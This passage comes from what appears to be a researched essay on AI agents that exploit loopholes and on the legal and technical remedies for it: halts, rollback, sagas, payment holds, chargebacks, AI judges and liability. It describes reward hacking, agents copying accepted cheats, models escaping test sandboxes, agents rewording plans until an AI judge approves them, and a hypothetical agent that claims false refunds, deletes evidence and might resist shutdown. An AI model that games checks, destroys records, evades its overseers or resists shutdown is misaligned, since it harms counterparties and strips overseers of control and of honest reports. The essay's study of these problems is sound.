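Prosecutors had argued that the brothers broke the standards expected of an honest validator. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, worried that this theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum. His objection to using criminal law is fair, because criminal law should give clear warning, but accepting it leaves the victims with no remedy for a scheme that a judge agreed might have defeated the software's purpose. Other defendants are already making similar arguments. A man accused of taking $53m from the exchange Uranium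 Finance says he did nothing malicious with its code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*.

Both judges applied a fraud statute that requires deception, not an anti-abuse doctrine. A general ban on manipulation, like the one FERC used against JPMorgan's electricity bids, might cover more of this conduct. Platforms could also make fraud easier to prove by publishing terms that forbid manipulation and require borrowers to repay.

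### What made recovery possible

| Case | Time to act | Time to respond | Share recovered | What made recovery possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | About 20 minutes | 5 seconds for the futures pause to end; hours to cancel trades | All for trades over 60% off; none for most others | Known members, a central record, settlement after three days |
| Quoine, 2017 | Minutes | About a day | All at first, but Quoine then owed B2C2 damages | Quoine's control of the accounts |
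| The DAO, 2016 | Hours | 33 days | Nearly all | A 27-day hold in the code, and agreement to rewrite the ledger |
| Mango Markets, 2022 | Under an hour | Days | About 60% | A deal with the trader |
| Peraire-Bueno, 2023 | 12 seconds | About a day to patch; 13 months to charge | None known | Nothing; the trade was final |

These five well-known cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that recovery depends less on how quickly someone responds than on where the money is at that point. The DAO's investors waited 33 days and got almost everything back, because the attacker could not yet spend the ether. Flashbots responded about thirty times faster but recovered nothing. Whoever holds the money also needs a recognised right to return it, which Quoine lacked.

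Delaying payments can therefore limit losses as a faster response would. In the earlier hypothetical case, AI agents took £500,000 an hour from a market for 72 hours, and the operator recovered none of the £36m. If the operator had held every payment for 48 hours, only the money from the first 24 hours would have been paid out by the time it acted, and the loss would have been £12m. A 72-hour hold would have prevented the loss entirely. The main drawback is that honest traders would also have had to wait for their money.

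Holds and cancellations worked in these markets because each system kept an agreed record of who owned what and allowed only a few kinds of action, such as buying, selling and borrowing. Everyone understood what it meant to cancel a trade. A general-purpose AI agent can send emails, delete files and sign up for services at dozens of companies in one afternoon. No single record covers all of these actions, and some can't be cancelled the way a trade can, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

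## Can the actions of an AI agent be stopped or undone?

The company that runs an AI agent can usually stop it, but can undo only part of what it has already done. The company has four possible responses: stop the agent, restore things to their earlier state, compensate people for effects it cannot reverse, or delay the agent's actions so that there is still time to cancel them. In the loss formula, stopping the agent shortens the response time, while restoration and compensation raise the recovery share. Delay keeps the gains recoverable.

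Suppose a wholesaler refunds £40 for any kettle that arrives in damaged packaging. It doesn't ask for the kettle back, because it assumes no shop could sell it. A retailer has told its AI agent to improve profit margins, and the agent notices that the policy covers a dented box even if the kettle inside is fine. At 9 p.m. on a Friday, the agent starts claiming refunds on kettles the retailer has already sold at full price. It makes 20 claims an hour, and the wholesaler's software pays each one immediately.

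Over the weekend the agent also emails 600 customers to ask for photographs of their boxes. It then deletes the retailer's inspection records, which show that the kettles were undamaged. When a manager finds out at 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent has already made 1,200 claims and collected £48,000.

### Halting the agent

After stopping the agent, the manager has to cancel the passwords and access keys it was using, in case it has started other programs that hold copies of them. She also has to clear anything the agent has scheduled, such as emails waiting to go out. The wholesaler could stop the claims without her help by suspending the retailer's account.

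Like a trading halt, stopping the agent prevents new losses, here £800 an hour, but does not reverse earlier ones. It can also leave work half finished. If the agent had filed a claim but not yet entered the payment in the accounts, the accounts would be wrong. The manager therefore needs a log of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit.

### Restoring the earlier state

Restoring an earlier state requires a copy of it saved beforehand. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves such copies while an agent works on a software project.

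1. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves a checkpoint. This covers the files in the agent's working folder and the agent's context, meaning the text the model is working from.
2. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint from a list.
3. It writes a note about what it has learned, such as which approach failed.
4. The system restores the files and the context to that checkpoint and adds the note.
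5. The agent continues from there.

On 82 engineering tasks, checkpoints raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the researchers restored the context but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, because changes from the abandoned attempt remained in the files.

The system restores only the working folder. It could bring back the inspection records if the retailer kept them there, but it could not recall the emails or recover the refunded money. The agent decides when to restore an earlier version, and it does so when it stops making progress. The refund agent never stopped making progress, so the manager would have to order the restoration herself.

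Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is undoing the action already has the power to put that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The retailer can meet all three for the inspection records if it has a backup. It cannot do so for the emails, because customers have read them. The wholesaler cannot restore its own position either, because the £48,000 is now in the retailer's bank account.

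Even a successful restoration can erase work that other people have done since the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after the agent has changed it. Putting back the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A more careful method compared the saved copy with the later versions and removed only the agent's changes. This worked when the colleague had edited a different paragraph, but when both had changed the same line, the software left the file as it was for a person to resolve. Similarly, removing a database table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone else had since added.

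The manager could make the same mistake on Monday. If her staff have already recorded the morning's deliveries, restoring Friday's backup would delete those entries.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes so that software can determine which actions need a person's approval. They applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 collections that connect AI models to other software.

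| Class | Example | Share of tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Reading the refund policy | 62.1% | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | 5.8% | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | Booking a ticket that the user can cancel for a fee | 3.4% | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Removing a colleague's access to a system | 7.3% | Ask every time |
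| R4, irreversible | Emailing customers | 21.5% | Never act without explicit permission |

Most of the tools only read information. Among those that change something, more than half are in the irreversible class.

These labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with help from AI. Sufi later reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the others put the tool in a higher class. The draft may therefore understate how many tools have irreversible effects, but a review by one of the classification's creators is weak evidence. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would notice a change.

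A single label for each tool may also be too crude. In the same study, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers.

### Compensating with a saga

When an action cannot be undone exactly, a company can prepare a second action to offset it. In 1987, database researchers proposed a method called a saga, which divides a long job into steps and gives each step a counter-step. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then cannot get a rental car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes agent systems that prepare counter-steps while planning a job and run them in reverse order if the job fails.

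A saga for the refund scheme would work backwards from the deletion:

1. Restore the inspection records from a copy saved before the agent deleted them.
2. Send the 600 customers a correction.
3. Repay the £48,000.

The order is useful because the retailer needs the records to work out which claims to repay. The correction doesn't fully reverse the first email, since some customers will have spent time looking for their boxes. Repayment depends on the retailer still having the money and being willing to return it. If it refuses, the wholesaler can deduct the sum from later refunds or sue.

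The larger difficulty is that a saga normally starts its counter-steps when a step fails, and every step of the refund scheme succeeded. A successful exploit produces no error for the software to detect, so a person or a separate checking system has to decide that the result was wrong and start the counter-steps.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that a more capable agent would still face these limits, because no amount of planning can unsend an email. It recommends changing the tools, for example by adding cancellation functions, and leaving irreversible steps until last. If the retailer's agent had postponed the emails and the deletion until the claims had been reviewed, the manager would have had only the money to deal with.

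Little research on AI agents addresses recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions based on that information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues call their counts estimates rather than a census, but they searched specifically for work on rollback, so they probably did not miss a large body of it.

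### Delaying the effect

The system puts the agent's request in a queue, where a person can cancel it during a fixed waiting period. If nobody does, the action takes effect when the period ends.

If the wholesaler had held every refund for 48 hours, by Monday morning it would have paid only the claims from the first 12 hours, a total of £9,600. The retailer could likewise have held the agent's emails until the office opened, and kept deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days.

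| Effect | Without a delay | With a delay | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| £48,000 in refunds | The retailer repays, voluntarily or under a court order | The wholesaler cancels £38,400 before paying | The wholesaler before payment; mainly the retailer afterwards |
| 600 emails | The retailer can only send a correction | The retailer cancels all of them | The retailer, before they go out |
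| Deleted records | The retailer needs a backup | The retailer takes them out of the bin | The retailer or its software provider |

The wholesaler can impose its delay without access to the agent and without knowing that an AI system made the claims. But someone has to check the queue during the delay. If the manager had been on holiday for a week and nobody at the wholesaler had checked, the delay would only have postponed the loss.

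### Card chargebacks

Card networks already reverse payments on a large scale through chargebacks. A buyer reports a problem, such as goods that never arrived, to the bank that issued the card. That bank claims the money back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence such as a delivery record. If the two banks cannot agree, the card network decides. Buyers often have about four months to complain.

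This works because merchants accept the rules when they sign up to take cards, just as brokers accept an exchange's rules on cancelled trades. If a merchant has gone out of business, its bank normally bears the loss. Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* cites a forecast that chargebacks will reach 324 million a year by 2028, up 24% from 2025.

Chargebacks would not help the wholesaler, because they let buyers recover payments but don't let merchants recover refunds. They are more relevant to people whose agents buy the wrong thing, but they don't suit that case well either. According to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, the process checks whether the cardholder authorised the payment. A shopper may have authorised the agent to spend the money and still not want what it bought.

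Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket meets every instruction, but the traveller has only one hour to clear customs and check in the bags again. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

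American law may not protect a consumer whose AI agent makes a bad purchase. Regulation E, which covers disputed electronic transfers from bank accounts, protects people against unauthorised payments. In *The payment infrastructure layer*, the law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price. The firm thinks the payment may count as authorised because the consumer gave the agent access to the account.

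### What the payment networks have said

Card networks have concentrated on identifying agents and recording what their users asked for. In October 2025 Visa announced a protocol that helps merchants recognise trusted agents. According to FBT Gibbons, it can also reject a payment that exceeds the user's limits before the payment goes through. In January 2026 *Inside agentic commerce*, by Mastercard executives Reiskind, McWaters and Vale, still described users' intent, fraud prevention and accountability as open challenges.

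Visa released rules for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to TinyFish, the rules require "cardholder-defined payment instructions" and require order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. These records show which payment went through, but the dispute process does not yet collect evidence of what the user asked for or why the agent chose one option over another. FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules.

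American Express went further in the same month, announcing that it would protect customers against mistaken purchases by registered agents, as Fortune (2026) reported. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the planned terms, which apply to its American credit cards. The agent must have sent the company the customer's confirmed instructions, and the customer must first try to return the goods. American Express may reject a claim if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

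These terms cover purchases that depart from the recorded instructions, so they give less protection when an agent follows the wording of an instruction but misses its purpose. The traveller with the impossible connection might get nothing, because the ticket matched everything the instructions specified.

An agent can also pay without using the card system. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay websites in stablecoins, which are digital tokens usually tied to the dollar. Payments settle instantly, and the payer has no right to a chargeback. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse payments, but they usually require a request from a court or law enforcement agency. A deployer that wants to be able to recover money should therefore restrict which payment methods its agent can use.

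### The cost of waiting

Delays and approval requests slow agents down, which makes them less useful. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to recordings of 1,209 harmless test runs. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, for more than one in five of the agent's actions. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without an approval request. At an average of 1.6 requests per run, a five-minute task would take about 21 minutes if a person took ten minutes to answer each request.

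The questions would also have caught some attacks. In 29 other runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent, and the researchers could identify the action that served the attacker. Their system would have paused all 29 runs. Simply asking before every change would have paused 18, with almost as many questions in the harmless runs as their system. The system would have paused the other 11 because it treats visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

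Blocking actions outright can interfere more with an agent's work. Kang and colleagues tested software that refuses any action without a good enough counter-step, using six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, and the more capable models often did worse. One of these, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.38 to 0.17 in the shop. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so part of that fall may be acceptable.

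Zhuang and colleagues compared checkpoints with a system that reviewed every action beforehand and rejected those it considered unsafe. With GPT-5.4, the reviews led to much worse results than using no safeguard, while checkpoints led to better ones. When a company can reliably restore the earlier state, it loses less by letting the agent act and correcting mistakes afterwards. It can then reserve approvals and delays for payments, messages and other actions it cannot undo.

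Shopping agents still mostly work with approvals. When ChatGPT gained Visa payments in June 2026, they had spending limits, mandatory approvals and a list of permitted retailers, according to Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers*. That caution seems reasonable, since Visa (2026) found in November that 22 AI models failed 42.8% of its simulated shopping tests, and even the best failed almost 18%. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers also want the final say. A shopper can approve a purchase with one tap on a phone, but approving 1,200 refund claims one by one would take a company so long that most agents wouldn't be worth using.

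The wholesaler could reduce this drawback by delaying only unusual activity. For example, it could pay each retailer's first ten claims a day immediately and hold the rest until an employee had checked them. Most honest retailers would notice no change. The agent's weekend claims spanned four calendar days, so it would have collected £1,600 before an employee checked the rest. An agent that learned the limit could stay within it, but at £400 a day it would need 120 days to collect the £48,000 that the agent took in one weekend.

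## Can an AI agent be judged by the purpose of its instructions?

An AI agent can be judged by the purpose of its instructions if someone has stated that purpose and kept a record of what the agent did. The agent can check its own plan against the purpose before acting, or an outside judge can check its actions afterwards. Models usually understand what an instruction is for, but some exploit its wording anyway, so self-review is a weak safeguard on its own. AI judges are fast, and the best ones are very consistent, but there is less evidence that they stay reliable when the agents they judge try to get past them.

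### What the standard would need

An anti-abuse doctrine for AI agents would need five things. For the retailer's agent that claimed refunds on undamaged kettles, these might be:

- **A stated purpose.** The wholesaler's policy says that refunds are for kettles the retailer cannot sell.
- **A record.** The wholesaler can see the claims, the inspection records and the agent's reasons for claiming.
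- **A judge.** Someone other than the agent decides whether the claims fit the purpose.
- **A remedy.** The judge can cancel the refunds or order the retailer to repay them.
- **An appeal.** The retailer can show that some of the kettles really were unsaleable.

The agent's instructions would not settle this case, because the refunds did improve the retailer's profit margins. The agent defeated the wholesaler's purpose, not the retailer's. A standard based only on the deployer's instructions would protect only deployers from their agents, so the standard would also have to cover the rules and contracts that the agent uses.

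The agent's stated reasons are the least dependable part of the record. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests treating this text as evidence of intent, like a person's written explanation. Kolt and colleagues warn that such text often fails to show why a model produced its answer. A judge could rely less on this text by asking, as FERC did about JPMorgan's electricity bids, whether the actions made sense apart from the payment they triggered.

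### Agents that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* proposes that agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt the user. The law would place duties on agents without giving them rights, and government agencies would have to test whether an agent obeys the law before deploying it. Courts could also let people cancel contracts that a henchman induced them to sign.

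When the law is unclear, an agent could follow its prediction of what a court would decide. It would have to ignore any chance of bribing the judge or hiding evidence. This method helps little with rules that rarely reach a court, including many that bind the executive branch.

The proposal deals better with lawbreaking than with loopholes. An agent that may not break the law has a strong incentive to look for legal routes to its goal, and *Law-Following AI* lists how to find and fix these loopholes among its open questions. Predicting how courts would rule does not solve this problem, as *Mitel* showed.

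Kolt and colleagues pay more attention to purpose. They want AI systems to use methods of legal interpretation as well as obey legal rules. For example, an agent's standing instructions might say only "respect privacy" when a user asks it to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts. The agent would look at how similar cases were decided and ask what the instruction was meant to protect. They also suggest adapting the professional rules that forbid lawyers from making frivolous or abusive claims. They admit that training models to pass tests of legal compliance could produce models that break the law in ways the tests miss.

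### Do models understand what a rule is for?

Models' judgments about whether someone broke a rule appear to balance its wording against its purpose much as people's do. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) reports tests of 13 models on short stories about possible rule-breaking. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A customer with a well-behaved guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, and one with a squawking parrot does the reverse.

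Both wording and purpose affected the models' answers. To check that the models were not just repeating published results, the researchers wrote new stories after four of the models had finished training, and also gave these stories to 115 people. The people and all four models gave the wording less weight in the new stories than in the old ones. More reasoning made no detectable difference for most of the reasoning models.

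A model can correctly identify an instruction's purpose and still act against it. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of the objects. When asked separately, all but the smallest models answered that the user wanted more than one. Yet in 318 of 480 trials, Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object, and it typically did so even when it had 10,000 to give.

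The researchers also tested sentences like "A and B or C", which can be read in two ways. In one test, an agent had to apply an ambiguous tax law to a client, and the researchers swapped the tax rates to see whether the agent changed its reading to suit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not exploited the word "some", was among the models that exploited these sentences more, so a model may pass one test of good faith and fail another.

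These were older models, and their instructions put them in conflict with the user. A model that handed over one gold ring may have been loyal to whoever told it to keep the rings. But models also exploit wording without such a conflict. In *Tmax* (2026), a small agent had to break a cipher and imported the secret key instead. It described this as cheating in its reasoning but submitted the answer anyway.

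Training seems to make a large difference. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found signs of cheating on most of twenty programming tasks, and more models tended to show them on harder tasks. But it reports that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had noticed earlier. Programming tests cover only part of the problem. In Legal Futures' *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (2026), three British academics point to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI escaped test environments and broke into outside databases. They blame training that did not prioritize following rules.

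Having an agent review its own plans is therefore most useful when training has already made the agent willing to act on what it finds. The agent also has to notice the problem, and the model in SocioHack flagged only 37% of its own exploits.

### How AI judges compare with human ones

The best evidence on AI judges comes from *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on a case that other researchers had already given to 61 American federal judges. A woman was badly injured in a car accident, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas law capped part of her damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law allowed the full $750,000.

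Some versions of the case used a rule, which applied the law of the state where the accident happened. Others used a standard, which applied the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers intended this to mean the state where both parties lived. The versions also differed in where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy.

GPT-5 gave the intended answer in all 200 runs, while the human judges gave it 52% of the time. Dislike of the cap may explain the difference, but sympathy for one side does not. The law called for the cap in 46% of cases, but the judges applied it in 31%. They departed further from the law under the standard than under the rule.

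This is strong evidence that GPT-5 is consistent, but weaker evidence that it judges well. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard had only one right answer, since it lets a judge weigh several connections to each state. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore have been legitimate uses of discretion. GPT-5 in effect treated the standard as a rule, which is worrying in a judge whose job is to look past the wording.

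A consistent model can also repeat the same mistake. GPT-4.1, an older model, was right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule, perhaps because it always chose the state where the parties lived. A human judge with that bias would affect one courtroom, but a company might use the same model to judge millions of actions.

Attempts to make a model decide cases more like a human judge have had little success. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran's earlier experiment with a war crimes case, the model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students did. Professional judges gave precedent less weight and were more lenient toward a sympathetic defendant. Changing the model's instructions did not eliminate this difference.

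An AI judge's verdict can also depend on how a question is presented. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) asked models whether various scenarios broke any of 57 rules. The models found fewer violations of a rule when they saw it among all the others than when they saw it alone. A company that keeps adding rules to its AI judge's instructions could therefore make the judge more lenient without meaning to.

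### What cheap judging changes

AI judges could make standards affordable where only rules were practical before. In the earlier example based on Kaplow's analysis, a rule became cheaper than a standard after 400 uses. If an AI judge cut the extra cost of applying the standard from £5,000 to 50p per use, the rule would become cheaper only after 4 million uses.

An AI judge is cheap to run, but its mistakes can do harm. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 1,000 are exploits, and the judge correctly classifies 99% of the exploits and 99% of the honest actions. It would catch 990 exploits and wrongly flag 9,990 honest actions. Only 9% of the flagged actions would be exploits, so cancelling them all would do a lot of harm. The company would do better to hold them for a closer look.

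Agents may also learn what the judge accepts. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied models in one programming environment and found visible cheating only in those that had learned to model how their work would be evaluated. If a developer rewards an agent whenever an AI judge approves its plan, the judge becomes another measure the agent can exploit. In SocioHack, for instance, later exploits used the vocabulary of the patches meant to stop them.

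An agent that is unsure about a plan could ask the AI judge for an advance ruling. But if it can ask many times, it can keep rewording a bad plan until one version passes. A company could limit the number of requests, keep the judge's verdicts out of training, and have people check a random sample of approved actions. It could also show the judge what an action did, such as who paid whom, and leave out the agent's description.

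### Could agents swamp the courts?

Agents could also exploit the procedures of the court meant to correct them. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates a court to study this. A plaintiff and a defendant take turns choosing from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. Software applies the procedural rules, and a simulated judge grants motions and punishes misconduct with set probabilities.

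Badhe compared four kinds of litigant. The first followed a simple script, and the second asked GPT-4o for each move. The third learned which broad tactic to use, such as delay, and asked GPT-4o for a matching move. The fourth learned its moves entirely by reinforcement learning. A pressure score measured how far each litigant raised its opponent's costs and burdens and pushed for a settlement with a weak case. Badhe flagged any case with a score of 0.6 or more.

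| Litigant | Win rate (settlement = half a win) | Pressure score, lenient judge | Pressure score, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 25% | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Learned tactics with GPT-4o | 57% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74% | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The litigants found ways to wear down an opponent without breaking a rule. In one case, the plaintiff made three moderate requests for documents, with a settlement offer in between, while the defendant spent its moves responding. But the litigants that put the least pressure on their opponents won most often, so the results do not show that imposing cost and delay is the best way to win. The ranking is also uncertain, because the reinforcement learner beat only the script when all four types played each other in a tournament.

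Tougher sanctions had little effect. Badhe writes that they reliably lowered the pressure scores, but the paper's figures do not support this. As the judge's tendency to impose sanctions rose from 0.10 to 0.90, the average score went from 24.6 to 25.7, well within the margin of error. One likely reason is that the litigants were using moves the rules allowed.

*LegalSim* is weak evidence about real courts. Badhe did not compare it with real cases, and the reinforcement learner was rewarded directly for increasing its opponent's burden. The simulated judge also behaves the same way no matter how many filings arrive, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a court is overloaded.

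Overload could be the greater danger. If a tribunal can decide 100 cases a day and agents raise the number it receives from 90 to 120, its backlog grows by 20 cases each working day. After 250 working days, a new claimant waits behind 5,000 cases, which take 50 working days to clear. Response times would keep growing even if all the extra claims failed.

Courts can defend themselves by charging for filings or by making a party pay for the burden it imposes. Badhe proposes linking such payments to the ratio between the two sides' burdens. AI judges could let a tribunal decide more cases, but agents could probably file more just as easily.

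### Mass decisions under the Digital Services Act

The European Union already has a system for challenging very large numbers of automated decisions. Its Digital Services Act has applied to most online platforms since February 2024. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user which law or term of service it relied on, what facts it considered and whether it used automated tools. Larger platforms issue billions of these statements a year.

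A user has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform must not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The user can also go to an independent dispute body approved by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, but it cannot force the platform to comply.

According to European Commission figures, users challenged about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the early years of the Act, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them (about 30%). In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

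These rates cover only challenged decisions, so they do not measure how often platforms are wrong overall. They show that complaints lead platforms to correct many mistakes, and that almost nobody uses the outside bodies. A dispute system for AI agents would probably also depend mainly on how well deployers handled complaints themselves.

To keep platforms from being flooded with complaints, the Act also requires them to temporarily stop processing complaints, after a warning, from anyone who frequently submits clearly unfounded ones. This rule would be harder to enforce against agents, which could file complaints under many names. Remedies would also be harder, since a platform can restore a post on its own, but a wholesaler needs someone else's help to recover a refund it has paid.

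### The rule-of-law objection

Critics of anti-abuse doctrines complain that a vague standard gives people too little warning. If a machine applies the standard, the public may also see its rulings as less legitimate. Posner and Saran doubt that voters or politicians would accept a judge they could not influence through appointments. They also think that the public may accept the law partly because human judges sometimes depart from its strict terms. If so, an AI judge that always followed the strict law would endanger the rule of law. Kolt and colleagues worry that AI systems will help to write and interpret the law that governs AI systems.

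Defenders can reply that the alternative is no more democratic. Developers already choose the values their models follow, and *Law-Following AI* argues that law has a better claim to govern agents because elected legislatures make it and courts settle disputes about it. This is a good argument for holding agents to the law, but it does not show that a machine should be the judge. Defenders could add that the human judges in the accident case disagreed so often that the outcome depended heavily on who heard it. That is unfair too, although people can appeal a human judge's decision and read the reasons for it.

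The objection is also weaker when a company judges only its own agent. An employer can stop an employee's plan for defeating the point of the job without asking a court, and an agent has no right to a hearing. The objection is much stronger when the decision costs an outsider money, as it would if the wholesaler's AI judge refused the retailer's honest claims.

As a compromise, the AI judge could make only decisions that are easy to reverse. It could hold a refund for two days or suspend an agent's account, but a person would decide whether the retailer permanently lost the money. The retailer would receive written reasons and could still go to court. If the AI judge made a mistake, an honest retailer would usually face only a short delay, and the wholesaler would not lose access to the money before a person had decided.

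## Who pays when an AI agent exploits a loophole, and does that deter?

The deployer is most likely to pay, because it gave the agent its task and usually received the money. The developer may also have to pay, especially if it could have foreseen the harm. Neither payment deters the agent directly, because an agent owns nothing and may not respond to penalties as a person does. Liability therefore deters exploitation only if it leads people to train, choose and supervise their agents differently.

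Becker's condition assumes that whoever chooses an exploit also keeps the gain and risks the fine. That assumption doesn't hold for the retailer's refund agent, which chose to claim for undamaged kettles, while the retailer received the £48,000 and the developer earned only its normal fee for the model.

### Kolt's case against relying on penalties

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares AI agents with human agents, such as employees and company directors. The law developed its controls for human agents, whose employers and shareholders use incentives before the work, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards. Kolt, a legal scholar, thinks all three may fail with AI agents.

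A bonus or the threat of a fine works on people because they want money, but a model pursues whatever it learned to pursue in training. A developer could train a model to seek money for itself, but the model would then have a reason to put its own interests ahead of the user's. Agency law exists largely to prevent that conflict. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty, and that incentives do little to fix incompetence. This point fits a chatbot that misstates a refund policy better than it fits the retailer's agent, which was competent at pursuing higher margins.

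Monitoring AI agents is hard because they can work faster than people can follow, and people struggle to check systems built to outperform them. Other AI systems can do the checking, but they may fail in the same ways. Enforcement is even harder. A company can switch an agent off, but this may be costly if the business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist. Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter an agent by default. If a developer trained it to value its freedom, it would have more reason to resist being switched off.

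### Desai and Riedl's reply

The legal scholar Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl are more hopeful. They agree that penalties do not discipline software, but they argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) that online commerce already restrains it in other ways. An agent can buy something only by sending a request to a seller's software through an interface, which specifies the information the request must contain. The seller's software then requests payment approval from the buyer's bank.

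In one example, a historian tells her agent to buy any book on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have raised their prices in response to each other until the cheapest copy costs $24m. The agent orders it, but her card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit. For smaller mistakes, she could set an alert for any purchase above $250 or request a chargeback. Sellers and banks could also refuse to deal with a company whose agents caused too many disputes, which gives the company a commercial reason to reduce errors.

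Kolt says agents are hard to monitor and then recommends tools for monitoring them. Desai and Riedl call this confused, but his position is that monitoring needs better tools, so the two sides disagree less than the criticism suggests. The hopeful view is weak because its best examples involve agents that spend too much of their own user's money, whereas the refund agent brought money in. The wholesaler's software paid the agent's claims because they contained all the required information, and no credit limit restricted what the retailer could receive. The wholesaler would have to build its own limits into the interface.

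### What Vaid's experiments show about deterrence

A penalty might still influence an agent that learns about it. Legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, whom Kolt cites, argue that a penalty deters a robot only if the robot is programmed to count it against an action. Even that may not be enough, because in SocioHack larger penalties barely changed the share of loopholes the model found.

Vaid's study of copied cheating comes closer to testing how agents react when someone else is punished. Vaid fixed the designs and analyses in advance and ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating.

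Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

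The closest thing to a deterrence test is the audit notice that cut copying from 96% to 68%. The notice reversed the acceptance and also told agents that the teammate who had cheated "was penalized". Most agents still copied the cheating. One explanation is that the record still showed them how to pass the test. A published judgment against a tax scheme also describes how the scheme worked, but it normally stops the scheme from saving tax.

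The experiment doesn't show that agents ignore penalties. The notice combined a reversal with a punishment, so their effects can't be separated. It didn't state the size of the punishment or say that other cheats would have the same consequences. The study also didn't include a deployer who would have to pay, and the deployer is the one a fine is meant to influence. A better test would vary the chance and size of a penalty that reduced the agent's own score, and would separately measure whether companies changed their agents' instructions when they had to pay.

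Vaid's results suggest that warnings work better before a cheat has been accepted than after. When the record did not label the cheat, one teammate's cheating led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A single warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the record did not label it. A company may therefore gain more by withholding approval until it has checked the work than by announcing a punishment later.

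### Who could be made to pay?

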